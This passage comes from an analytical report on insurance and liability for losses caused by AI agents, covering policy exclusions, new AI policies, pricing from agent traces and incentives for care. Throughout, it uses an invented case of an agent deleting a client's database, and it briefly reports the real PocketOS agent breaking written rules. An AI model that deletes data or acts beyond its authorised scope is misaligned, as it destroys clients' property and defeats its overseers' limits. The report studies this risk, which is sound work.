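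Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. The NotPetya malware of 2017 cost the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion, and Merck claimed on its property policies. Its insurers relied on an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023 because the exclusion did not clearly extend to such an attack. In July 2019, according to Regulation Tomorrow, Lloyd's of London issued a bulletin requiring policies either to exclude losses from cyber events or to cover them expressly, starting with property damage and moving on to liability.

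In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) sees the same pattern happening faster with AI. Firms could already buy separate cyber insurance by the time insurers wrote cyber exclusions into general liability policies, but customers may not have that option with AI. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI coverage from state-licensed insurers. That research concerned building contractors, so IT firms may have more choice.

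The insurer W.R. Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for errors and omissions policies, among others, which threatens an IT contractor far more than the ISO forms do. According to Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, it removes claims "arising out of" anyone's use or development of AI, even if the use is only alleged. Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, showed London underwriters a specimen with the same core wording. It also removes claims over inadequate AI training or procedures, and over any service that incorporates AI, so a contractor could not keep its cover by blaming the engineer who supervised the agent. The definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which, read literally, covers an ordinary spam filter.

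### Filed, offered and in force

A state-licensed insurer normally has to file a new policy form with the state's regulator before using it. Several more steps must follow before customers lose any cover, though press coverage sometimes treats the filing as if they already had.

| Stage | What has happened | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | The insurer has submitted the form to a state | 4,078 records by 31 July 2026 |
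| In force with the state | The insurer may use the form there | 2,369 of those records |
| Offered | The insurer proposes the form to a customer, usually at renewal | Reports by brokers and lawyers, but no count |
| In force on a policy | The customer's own policy contains the exclusion | Individual examples, but no count |

The figures come from the Trades Coverage research. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, adds that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents by April. The headline goes further than the evidence, because each record shows only that an insurer has dealt with one state about one form. An insurer that files the same form in forty states can create forty records without adding it to any policy.

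*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big “I”, the American association of independent insurance agents, calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool". Ropes & Gray reports that several insurers have publicly said they have no current plans to use theirs. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). But some insurers have started using AI exclusions. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes one from an actual policy that applies to claims "in any way involving" the customer's use of generative AI.

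Regulators are unlikely to stop insurers from adding AI exclusions. Big "I" cites an analysis of filings from January to April 2026 in which regulators had approved about 41% and refused fewer than 1%, which suggests that most of the others were still pending. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* relays an approval rate of over 80% for requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. The filing counts also leave out insurers outside the state licensing system, which write a good deal of specialist technology cover. A contractor can find out whether its own policy has an AI exclusion only by reading the endorsements.

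### When a loss "arises out of" AI

If an agent deletes a database by itself, the loss arises out of AI on any reading of that phrase. This is less clear when an employee used an AI tool. For example, an engineer might ask an AI assistant for a command, read the suggestion and run it, or might use AI only to draft the maintenance notice and then delete the wrong database by hand.

American courts often read "arising out of" to require only some causal connection. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* warns that even incidental use of an AI tool may trigger the ISO exclusions. On that reading, the suggested command falls within the exclusion, but the maintenance notice probably doesn't, because it did nothing to cause the deletion. An insurer could argue that an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" AI applies even to the notice.

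Policyholders have good arguments against AI exclusions. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* (2026) points out that exclusions have to be clear and that courts read them narrowly. Policyholder Pulse adds that an insurer with a duty to defend must generally defend a whole lawsuit if any part of it might be covered, and that courts dislike an exclusion that effectively eliminates the cover the customer paid for. That last argument is strongest for a contractor that uses agents in all its work, and weaker if the contractor knowingly accepted the exclusion for a lower premium. Both publications are written for policyholders. A lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal in July 2026 said no leading court decision had yet tested an AI exclusion.

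Older cases show how much the governing law could matter when a loss has two causes. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man was hunting rabbits from a moving car with a pistol whose trigger he had filed down. The car hit a bump, and the gun went off and injured a passenger. His home insurer excluded injuries "arising out of the use" of a vehicle, but the California Supreme Court held that it had to pay because filing the trigger was an independent cause that the policy covered. In *Wayne Tank v Employers Liability* (1974), a factory burned down after a supplier had fitted an unsuitable plastic pipe and left the heating on overnight. The English Court of Appeal held that an insurer does not have to pay if the policy covers one effective cause of a loss and excludes another.

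Suppose a contractor's engineer forgot to set up a client's backups, and a year later the contractor bought an agent that deleted the client's database. In California, the contractor could argue that the missing backups were an independent cause, as the filed gun trigger was in *State Farm v. Partridge*. In England, the insurer would rely on *Wayne Tank* and refuse to pay.

The wording of the client's claim also matters. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* argues that cover usually depends on the legal character of a claim, not the technology involved. A client that wants the insurer to pay will therefore write about backups and passwords and mention the agent as little as possible, while the insurer will ask for the logs. If the parties in the invented case disputed whether an agent had acted at all, as they did in the Swedish television case, the answer could be worth $2 million to the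 insurer.

### Insurers that confirm cover

Maschke, Nelson and Simek report in *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* that cyber insurers have mostly resisted adding AI exclusions, and that some have added wording to confirm cover for AI-related incidents. One of these, Coalition, has an endorsement that extends the policy to events in which AI caused a failure of a computer system's security, and to fraudulent payment instructions sent with deepfakes. This mainly helps victims of attacks, so a client would still want system failure cover for an agent's mistakes.

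The reports conflict. Jeziorski (2026), in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, says insurers have quietly added exclusions for "autonomous decision-making systems" to renewals, including those of cyber policies. Jeziorski gives no numbers and is a managing director at Founder Shield, an insurance broker with an interest in customers reviewing their cover. Fenwick finds cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks. Both can be right if a minority of cyber insurers have added exclusions. A client cannot tell from the market average whether its own policy has one.

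Even without an exclusion, a contractor can lose cover if it gives inaccurate answers on its application form. Hopkins suggests that insurers ask who checks an AI system's output and what training its users receive. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that its customer, International Control Services, had misstated how it used a second login check. The customer agreed to the cancellation. A contractor also risks losing its cover if it says an engineer approves every command but lets its agent run commands automatically.

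English law is more lenient if the misstatement was neither deliberate nor reckless. Under the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer that would have charged a higher premium can reduce the payment in proportion. If the contractor paid a $10,000 premium and the insurer would have charged $20,000 for a true answer, the insurer owes half of the $450,000, or $225,000. The contractor pays the other $225,000 on top of its retention.

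## Insurance written for AI agents

If an AI exclusion removes the contractor's errors and omissions cover, the contractor in the invented case has to pay the whole $500,000 itself. A few insurers now sell policies that expressly cover AI, including some meant for agents, but these policies are still a small part of the market. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells one of the new policies. The co-authors come from insurers, brokers, AI companies and research groups, and do not necessarily endorse every claim.

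### Five policies and the deleted database

In November 2026, Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized American businesses against cyber risks, announced the policy closest to the invented case. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes its terms. Details of the other four come from *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. "Not stated" in the table means that neither source gives the term.

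| Policy | Trigger | Whose loss | Limit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowbell, from 1 January 2027 | An "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authorised scope or acting without required approval | The customer's own losses and others' claims | Not stated | For small and medium-sized US businesses |
| AIUC | Not stated | Not stated | $50 million | Certification against AIUC's own standard |
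| Armilla | AI underperformance, hallucinations, inaccuracies, regulatory violations | Not stated | $25 million | Not stated |
| Munich Re aiSure | Accuracy or error rate misses an agreed target | Not stated | Not stated | Insurer and customer agree the target in advance |
| Testudo | A legal claim during the policy period | Others' claims | Not stated | For medium-sized and large businesses using generative AI |

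The deletion in the invented case looks like an "AI Incident" under Cowbell's policy, but an agent can exceed its authorised scope only if the contractor set one. A contractor that gave its agent an administrator's password and no written limits may have to rely on another part of the trigger, such as unsafe output. Contractors should therefore write down what each agent may do before they buy the policy.

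The type of claim could cause more difficulty. Cowbell's announcement lists claims over discrimination, copyright and trademark infringement, bodily injury, and property damage from an "autonomous digital action". The client's claim is for financial loss, and it may not count as property damage because insurers often define property to exclude data. The list is not exhaustive, though, and one of Cowbell's examples supports the contractor's case for cover. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a bookkeeping firm whose agent files tax returns using outdated rates. Its clients incur penalties and sue the firm for purely financial loss caused by bad service. A contractor should ask Cowbell to confirm in writing that the policy treats a deleted database the same way.

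The client could buy the Cowbell policy too, but it would first have to establish that a contractor's agent counts as its own AI tool. The announced cover for a customer's own losses includes investigating and containing the incident, correcting the AI's output and replacing money lost in transactions. Cowbell also mentions the cost of restoring operations, but its list does not include lost profit, which is $2.25 million of the client's $4 million loss. Cowbell will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, outside the state licensing system. In most states, the fund that protects customers of a failed insurer does not cover such policies.

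Testudo's policy depends on someone making a legal claim, so it fits the claim against the contractor better than the client's own loss. The contractor may be too small to buy it. Armilla could cover the deletion as underperformance or an inaccuracy, and its $25 million limit is more than six times the loss, but the contractor would want the policy to mention deletion explicitly. AIUC's limit is also ample, but its coverage requires the contractor to have had its agent certified first.

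Munich Re's product would probably pay nothing if an agent deleted the client's database, because the agent could still have met the agreed accuracy target. The product suits a tool that makes many similar decisions, such as the mortgage-screening system that Munich Re has evaluated and insured.

Some insurers instead add AI cover to existing policies, as CFC did in seven product lines in June 2026. AXA XL's 2024 addition to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not users of outside services such as ChatGPT, according to CSIS. It would therefore not cover a contractor that runs a coding agent on another company's model.

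### Certification and monitoring as conditions of cover

AIUC launched in July 2025 with a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers the security, safety and reliability of agents and other systems built on language models. To meet it, a company has to pass an audit and reach required scores in tests, which outside evaluators repeat every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

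Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other frameworks, including the international standard ISO 42001 and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework. Of the four, only AIUC-1 requires particular test scores. They acknowledge that three of them work for AIUC and that its standard is more burdensome and changes more often than the others. They also expect American courts to look to the government framework when judging reasonable care. An AIUC-1 certificate would therefore rarely decide a negligence claim, but the test records behind it could help a contractor defend one.

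Security tests of an agent may miss the risk of accidental deletion. Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts, ask applicants about the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent may do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access private data, and either communicate externally or make significant internal changes. The rule stops an attacker from using a malicious message to steal or alter data. The agent in the invented case could read private data and change the database, but it needed no untrusted input to delete the database, so it could have complied with the rule. An underwriter worried about deletion should also ask who can delete the backups.

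CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations that check AI systems against such standards. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five of them from July 2027, and passing a check under the pilot will count as evidence in civil lawsuits. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks and other issuers paid the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence and that their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. Those rules reduce the conflict of interest, but verifiers would still depend on fees from the companies they check. An insurer that pays for the losses has a stronger reason to be strict. CSIS also has an interest in the licensing idea, because its paper was funded by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed it.

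Harbor, a San Francisco company that announced $10 million in funding in October 2026, plans to monitor AI agents continuously. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), its software lists every agent a company runs and reassesses each one's risk whenever its model, tools or data change. It also checks each decision against the company's rules and blocks any that break them. Harbor says it will insure the risk that remains, but the article doesn't identify an insurer, a coverage limit or what would trigger coverage.

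The PocketOS agent broke written rules because nothing outside the model enforced them. If Harbor's software works as described, it would have blocked that deletion, but not one that the rules allowed, such as the deletion of data that the agent had wrongly labelled as test data. Harbor's insurance would have to cover mistakes of that kind, along with failures of its own software.

### How insurers set the price

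To set a premium, an insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the frequency of claims multiplied by their average size. It then adds a loading, an extra charge in case the estimate is wrong or a year is unusually bad, and an allowance for its costs and profit.

Suppose one contractor in 200 has a database deletion each year, and each deletion leads to a successful claim. The policy has the same $50,000 retention and $2 million limit as the errors and omissions policy in the invented case. The insurer doubles the expected loss to allow for uncertainty, then divides the result by 0.6 because 40% of the premium goes to costs and profit.

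| The contractor's position | Insurer pays per deletion | Expected loss per year | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 liability cap | $450,000 | $2,250 | $7,500 |
| No cap | $2,000,000 | $10,000 | $33,333 |
| No cap, backups beyond the agent's reach | $50,000 | $250 | $833 |

The loading matters because nobody knows how often deletions happen. If one contractor in 50 has a deletion, the expected loss under the cap is $9,000, which is more than the whole $7,500 premium. The table also leaves out defence costs, which would raise every price.

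Trout and colleagues propose a formula that multiplies severity, probability and the amount of AI use, then adjusts for the system's design, the industry and the risk of many claims at once. They would estimate probability by testing the customer's own agent under realistic conditions, and the largest plausible loss by trying to make the agent fail. They would measure use directly, for example by counting calls to the model, rather than infer it from revenue, because one contractor may run agents for ten minutes a week while another with the same revenue runs them all day.

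### Pricing from the record of what an agent did

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that an insurer needs to know more than the model and the customer's size, because the same model can be harmless in a test system and ruinous in a financial one. They price each episode, which consists of one task for one customer and the log of the agent's actions, called a trace.

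The method uses fixed rules that an insurer or customer can inspect. A program sorts each action in the trace into a type, such as reading, writing or deleting. It scores the action on how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The program combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets to estimate the chance and size of a claim, then applies the policy's deductible and limit to find the expected payment.

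The premium is

P = (1 + θ) × E + λ × T

where E is the expected payment, θ is a percentage added to it, T is the average payment in the worst 5% of cases, and λ is the weight on those cases. Under the $500,000 cap, the invented contractor's policy has an E of $2,250. One year in 200 brings a $450,000 payment, so a tenth of the worst 5% of years do, and T is $45,000. With λ at 0.3, one of the values the paper tests, and θ at zero, the premium is $2,250 + $13,500 = $15,750 before costs. Most of it pays for the risk of a bad year.

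Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated episodes, covering four kinds of customer and four kinds of task, and on 1,000 real traces from coding agents. They used 31 public cases to set the scale of losses and checked their loss categories against 10,037 recorded incidents. In the simulation, a single price for every user of a product missed the expected claim by an average of $17,700 per episode, while prices based on traces missed by $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, and some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. The low-risk customers would then leave, and the price for everyone else would rise.

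Accurate prices did not reduce the worst losses. To reduce them, the system had to stop a risky action or send it to a reviewer before the agent carried it out. On the real traces, it did this when the expected saving exceeded the cost of checking, and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers gave the same protection but had to check 51.3% of episodes, compared with 18.8% for the trace method.

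These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. They include no insurer's claims, and the simulated losses came from rules much like those that set the prices, so the $569 error is partly a result of that similarity. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels, which shows that the rules are reasonable but not that the dollar amounts are right. The real traces are mostly about coding, and only 41 of the 1,000 belong to the financial customer profile. The risk score was also only modestly good at identifying danger. It scored 0.637 on 5,000 coding traces, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.676 for a trained model whose reasoning is harder to inspect.

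The method also requires a narrow job description for the agent, with fixed tasks and permissions, because an insurer cannot compare the traces of an agent that may do anything. The method could work for a contractor whose agent only updates a database, but not for a freelancer who uses one agent for everything.

*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) takes a simpler approach and bases the price mainly on the agent's authority. The scale runs from assistants that only give advice, through tools that need approval for important actions, to agents that act alone, groups of agents, and machines that act in the physical world. An underwriter can place a customer on this scale from an application form. Xu and colleagues' method is more precise but requires logs, which a new customer may not have. Zhu does not test the framework, so the paper gives no evidence that the levels match real losses.

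Zhu also doubts that one policy can cover every loss an agent causes, and proposes coordinated policies with rules for dividing a loss that has several causes. The contractor in the invented case would need such rules if it held both errors and omissions cover and an AI policy. Its errors and omissions insurer could blame the agent and cite an AI exclusion, and its AI insurer could blame the engineer who gave the agent the password.

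### Few records, changing models and shared faults

Insurers can price fire and car insurance using decades of claims, but they have very few claims involving AI agents. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market in 2025 and found that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". Public incident databases rarely include costs. Allianz's *AI Risk* adds that losses lag behind adoption, so a year with few losses does not prove that agents are safe.

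Trout and colleagues point out that insurers can estimate the cost of an AI agent's accident from similar accidents without AI. Restoring a database costs about the same whether a technician or an agent deleted it. It is much harder to estimate how often agents cause such accidents, because nobody counts how often they work on live databases without one. The AI losses CSIS cites, from C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, are of little help in pricing a deleted database, since a wrong fare and mass copying are different risks.

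Agents also change during the policy year. The tool supplier may switch to a new model, and the contractor may give the agent more access. Trout and colleagues report that the length of coding tasks that agents can finish alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy, and the insurer would be covering work not described on the application. Quarterly tests or charges based on use reduce this problem, but a test cannot show how a model released after it will behave.

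The most serious difficulty is that many customers use the same model. Three providers supply over 80% of the models that businesses use, according to Trout and colleagues. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, quoted in the Royal Gazette, warns that one critical flaw could cause claims from thousands of unrelated policyholders at once.

Suppose an insurer sells the $7,500 policy to 1,000 contractors. After costs and profit, it has $4.5 million for claims, enough for ten deletions. If each contractor independently has a one in 200 chance of a deletion each year, the insurer expects five claims a year, and the chance of more than ten is less than 2%.

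Now suppose the deletions come from faulty model updates. In one year out of 20, an update makes agents delete databases at a tenth of the contractors, and in other years nothing happens. The average frequency is still one in 200, but in the bad year 100 contractors claim $45 million. Selling more policies does not help, because with 10,000 contractors insured, claims in the bad year would total $450 million against $45 million set aside.

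Xu and colleagues express this as a formula. If q is the chance of a shared fault, the variance of the average claim per customer approaches q(1 − q) × (A − B)² as the insurer sells more policies, where A is the average claim in a year with the fault and B the average in other years. Here q is 0.05, A is $45,000 and B is zero. Selling more policies therefore can't bring the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, below about $9,800, which is more than four times the expected loss of $2,250.

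The danger is smaller in practice because each provider runs several models with different weaknesses and many developers keep a second provider ready. A backup provider helps when a model stops working, but not when the model runs the wrong command.

Insurers mainly protect themselves by setting low limits and excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions for now. In the invented case, the insurer could argue that the deletion was the model's mistake, and the contractor would have to blame its own engineer's careless choice of password to keep its cover. But in a negligence claim by the client, the contractor would want to show that its staff were careful. To find the cause, Trout and colleagues suggest running the same instructions on the model alone, which is possible only if the contractor kept detailed logs.

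### The $100 billion scenario and a federal backstop

Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars. For the larger figure, they assume that insurers suddenly withdraw cover, businesses stop adopting AI and investors leave, much as construction projects stalled when terrorism insurance collapsed after 11 September 2001. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, rightly describes the $100 billion as a scenario, not a forecast. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. AIUC does profit if businesses believe the warnings. The mechanism is still plausible, since insurers have withdrawn from terrorism and nuclear risks before, but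 without a probability, the scenario cannot help an insurer set a price.

CSIS proposes two main remedies for missing data and shared faults. It would start with a database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies would report ordinary incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots and air traffic controllers have reported near misses to a NASA programme since 1976. A new law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

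Voluntary reporting depends on companies seeing little risk in it. Pilots get some protection against action by regulators, but a contractor that has deleted a client's database is more worried about being sued by the client. It would need a promise that nobody could use its report in court. Trout and colleagues support a shared database but think some disclosure will have to be compulsory, because no company wants to publicise near misses. They add that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information. CSIS's compulsory reports would not cover damage to an ordinary firm's order database, so contractor cases could remain largely unreported.

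The other remedy is a federal backstop, in which the government pays for catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot cover. CSIS would model it on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which shares the cost of nuclear accidents between operators, their industry and the government. Trout and colleagues sketch a version in which private insurance would pay about the first $500 million and an industry fund would pay up to the low tens of billions. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the scheme now but wait for incident data before setting its terms.

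The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market is growing. CSIS answers that, if so, the government backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But a government guarantee can encourage companies to take more risk even before it pays anything, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal terrorism scheme has done so. The industry layers reduce this problem by making companies pay first.

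A backstop also needs a clear definition of the event that triggers it. A nuclear accident is easy to identify, but a faulty model might cause thousands of small losses in different industries over several months, and lawyers could argue for years about whether they were one event. Even a clear definition would not help the client in the invented case, whose $4 million loss is far too small to trigger a backstop. If the same fault struck 1,000 such clients, the $4 billion total would exceed the private layer but still fall within the industry fund, below the level at which the government would pay.

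## How the split of the loss affects the care taken

Under a typical contract, the contractor in the invented case owes $500,000 of the $4 million loss. Its insurer may pay $450,000 of that, and the suppliers of the tool and the model pay almost nothing. These shares can also affect how much care each firm takes, because a firm that expects to bear little of a loss has little financial reason to prevent it.

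### When a precaution pays

Guido Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) was an early economic treatment of this problem, and the economist J. P. Brown proved the main results in 1973. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, sets out the standard model. A party spends x on care, an accident happens with probability p(x), and the accident causes harm h. The total cost to society is

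x + p(x) × h

Spending more on care makes harm less likely, but beyond some point another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. A party that has to pay for its care and all the harm stops spending at that point, which is best for everyone. A party that pays for only part of the harm stops sooner.

Suppose an approval step for deletions, together with backups that the agent cannot reach, would cost the contractor $20,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of the $4 million accident from 2% to 0.5%. Both percentages are assumptions, since nobody has measured the real ones. The expected loss would fall from $80,000 a year to $20,000, so the two measures would save $60,000 a year and cost $20,000. Whether the contractor gains from them depends on how much it would have to pay after an accident.

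| Most the contractor would pay | Fall in its expected yearly payment | Yearly gain from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $7,500 | −$12,500 |
| $1,000,000 | $15,000 | −$5,000 |
| $1,333,333 | $20,000 | $0 |
| $2,000,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| $4,000,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |

The precaution is worth its $20,000 yearly cost to the contractor only if the contractor would bear more than about $1.33 million of the loss ($20,000 divided by 0.015). A contractor that skips the precaution is careless under Judge Hand's formula, but with a $500,000 cap it is $12,500 a year better off doing so. A higher cap of $2 million for data loss doesn't change this if the exclusions still leave the client only $750,000 to claim, because the precaution then saves the contractor $11,250 a year, less than it costs.

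Even a low liability cap leaves contractors with a reason to take cheap precautions. If an engineer can remove the agent's permission to delete storage for $500, and this lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, the change is worth making for any contractor that would owe more than $50,000 if the accident happened. Caps mainly discourage expensive measures, such as independent storage, regular restoration tests and staff with time to read approval requests.

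### Careful contractors and how much they use agents

The table applies to a contractor that promised a result and pays after every accident. A contractor that promised only reasonable care owes nothing if it took the precaution, so taking it removes all of the expected payment. If the client could always prove carelessness, the break-even liability would fall to $1 million ($20,000 divided by 0.02). With a 60% chance of proof, as in the earlier examples, it would be about $1.67 million.

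*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) analyses a different weakness of negligence. Courts examine how carefully a party did something but seldom ask whether it should have done it so often. Suppose the contractor already takes the $20,000 precaution and could earn another $15,000 a year by putting an agent on a second live system. If that system has the same 0.5% chance of a $4 million accident, the new work adds $20,000 a year in expected loss. Under negligence, a careful contractor owes nothing for that loss, so it accepts the work. It would decline if it had to pay for every accident in full. This matters for agents because a contractor can run another one at so little cost.

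A negligence rule can also lead to too much care. Shavell notes that if courts misjudge how careful a party was, some parties take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found negligent. With agents, an engineer might approve every harmless command, leaving too little attention for the dangerous ones.

### The client's own backups

Paying the client in full also has a drawback, since a client that expects full compensation has no financial reason to protect itself. In the invented case, an independent copy of the database would reduce the loss from $4 million to $1 million. Suppose the copy costs the client $5,000 a year. While the contractor takes no precautions, the copy reduces the expected loss by $60,000 a year, which is 2% of $3 million. If the contractor pays for the whole loss, the client saves nothing by keeping the copy.

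A $500,000 cap solves this problem because the client then bears the whole $3 million loss that the copy would prevent. The law addresses the same problem by reducing or refusing compensation to a careless victim. In Shavell's model, a rule that makes the injurer pay unless the victim was negligent leads both sides to take the right amount of care.

The milder English rule works less reliably. If a court cuts damages for the avoidable $3 million by 25%, a client without a copy loses $750,000. At a 2% chance of an accident, the expected reduction is $15,000 a year, so the $5,000 copy is worth buying. Once the contractor has cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected reduction falls to $3,750 a year and the client is better off not buying the copy, although it would still prevent $15,000 a year in expected loss.

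### Contractors too poor to pay

Removing the cap may not make the contractor careful enough, because a firm cannot lose more than it has. Lawyers call a party that could not pay a judgment in full "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they may cause take too little care and take on too much risky work.

The contractor in the invented case can raise $600,000. Without a cap, the precaution lowers its expected payment by 1.5% of that sum, or $9,000 a year. This is only $1,500 more than under the $500,000 cap and less than half the cost of the precaution. A freelancer with $50,000 would save $750 a year. An unlimited promise from a small firm therefore does little to increase the care it takes. Owners can weaken the incentive further by keeping money out of the firm that signs the contract.

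The threat of bankruptcy may deter a founder more than this arithmetic implies, because founders put their reputations and years of work into a firm. But if a $1 million accident is enough to bankrupt the firm, the founder has no financial reason to pay for measures that would only reduce the damage from $4 million to $1 million.

### Paying the contractor to be careful

A low cap need not lead to careless work if the client knows about the risk. The client bears $3.5 million of the loss from an accident, so the precaution lowers its expected loss by $52,500 a year. The contractor would need at least $12,500 extra to take the precaution, and any extra fee between those two amounts leaves both better off. Shavell makes the general point about products. Customers who fully understand the risks pay less for dangerous products, so sellers have the right incentives even without liability.

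The client has to know that it is getting the precautions it paid for. A contractor that collects the extra fee and skips them saves $20,000, while its expected payment under the cap rises by only $7,500. The client can check some precautions easily. For example, it can ask the contractor to restore the database from the separate backup each quarter while one of the client's staff watches. It is much harder to check whether an engineer reads the approval requests or just clicks through them.

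If the client cannot check whether the contractor takes the precaution, it can make the contractor liable for more of the loss, which gives the contractor a reason to take it. Suppose the parties agree a $2 million cap and drop the exclusions. The contractor then expects to spend $30,000 a year with the precaution ($20,000 plus 0.5% of $2 million) and $40,000 without it, so it takes the precaution even though nobody is checking. Its expected yearly costs are $20,000 higher than they were under the old contract, when it skipped the precaution, and it will want that much added to its fee. The client's expected loss falls from $70,000 a year to $10,000. The bargain fails if the contractor has only $600,000 and no insurance.

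### Reputation, and suppliers with nothing at stake

A contractor that loses a client's database may also lose the client. If the account earns $100,000 a year in profit and would have lasted three more years, an accident costs the contractor $800,000 including the capped payment, and the precaution saves an average of $12,000 a year. For the precaution to pay for itself, the accident would also have to drive away other clients worth about $533,000 in profit. That could easily happen after a public disaster, but it is less likely if the parties settle privately, and Halamish and Tokarev suspect that many companies keep such incidents quiet.

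Publicity can quickly change how a supplier behaves. Railway added a delay to deletions made through its API soon after Crane's post about PocketOS, without a court order. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that markets discipline firms best over harm to their own customers, who can leave. Outsiders, such as the client's customers, can't put that pressure on the contractor or the tool supplier.

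Liability gives suppliers little financial reason to prevent accidents, even when the benefit would be huge. Suppose a tool supplier has 10,000 customers like the invented contractor and could build a forced pause before deletions for $1 million. If the pause reduced each customer's annual chance of the accident by 1.5 percentage points, it would prevent 150 accidents and $600 million in losses a year. Without the pause, the supplier would owe at most $12,000 for each of those accidents, or $1.8 million a year if every contractor sued and won. If one in ten did, it would owe $180,000 a year, and the pause would take more than five years to pay for itself. The pause would also annoy some customers, who buy agents to save time.

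Zhang and Xu (2026) reach a similar result in *Delegation Rights*, using a mathematical model of agents that operate accounts on digital platforms. In the model, an agent's provider invests too little in safety because some of the harm falls on the platform and on other people, so the provider gets only part of the benefit of making the agent safer. The model is about who may control access to an account, not about deleted data, and its simulations are illustrations. But the same mechanism leaves the tool supplier in this case with little reason to build the pause.

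### How insurance changes the calculation

Moral hazard is insurers' term for people taking less care once someone else will pay. With the $500,000 cap and a $50,000 retention, an accident costs the insured contractor only $50,000. If the premium is the same with or without the precaution, taking it saves the contractor $750 a year.

A premium that depends on care restores the contractor's incentive to take care. When the contractor takes the precaution, the insurer's expected payment falls from $9,000 a year to $2,250. If the insurer passes on this $6,750 through a lower premium, the contractor saves $7,500 in total, the same as it would without insurance. That is still $12,500 less than the precaution costs.

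However, insurers charge more than the expected payment, which can encourage contractors to take care. With the same allowances for uncertainty, costs and profit as in the earlier pricing example, the premium would be $30,000 for the careless contractor and $7,500 for the careful one. The $22,500 discount, plus the $750, would more than cover the $20,000 precaution, although the cap alone would not have persuaded the contractor to buy it. But the insurer has to be able to tell the two contractors apart and give the careful one the whole difference.

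An insurer can also refuse to cover contractors that lack separate backups. This works best if clients require proof of insurance, because a contractor without cover would then lose a $500,000 contract.

The evidence on whether insurance makes people careless is mixed. In the theoretical model in *Cyber Insurance and Risk Management* (Hui, Hui and Yue, 2019), insured firms spend less on preventing incidents and more on limiting the damage afterwards. *Cyberinsurance adoption strategies and security of online behaviour* reports an online experiment with 4,800 people in four countries. Participants who bought insurance kept up their protection or improved it, and they made better decisions when premiums depended on protection. The experiment is weak evidence of how an IT firm would decide to spend $20,000, because participants were playing an online game and many bought more protection than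 made economic sense.

### What cyber insurers did

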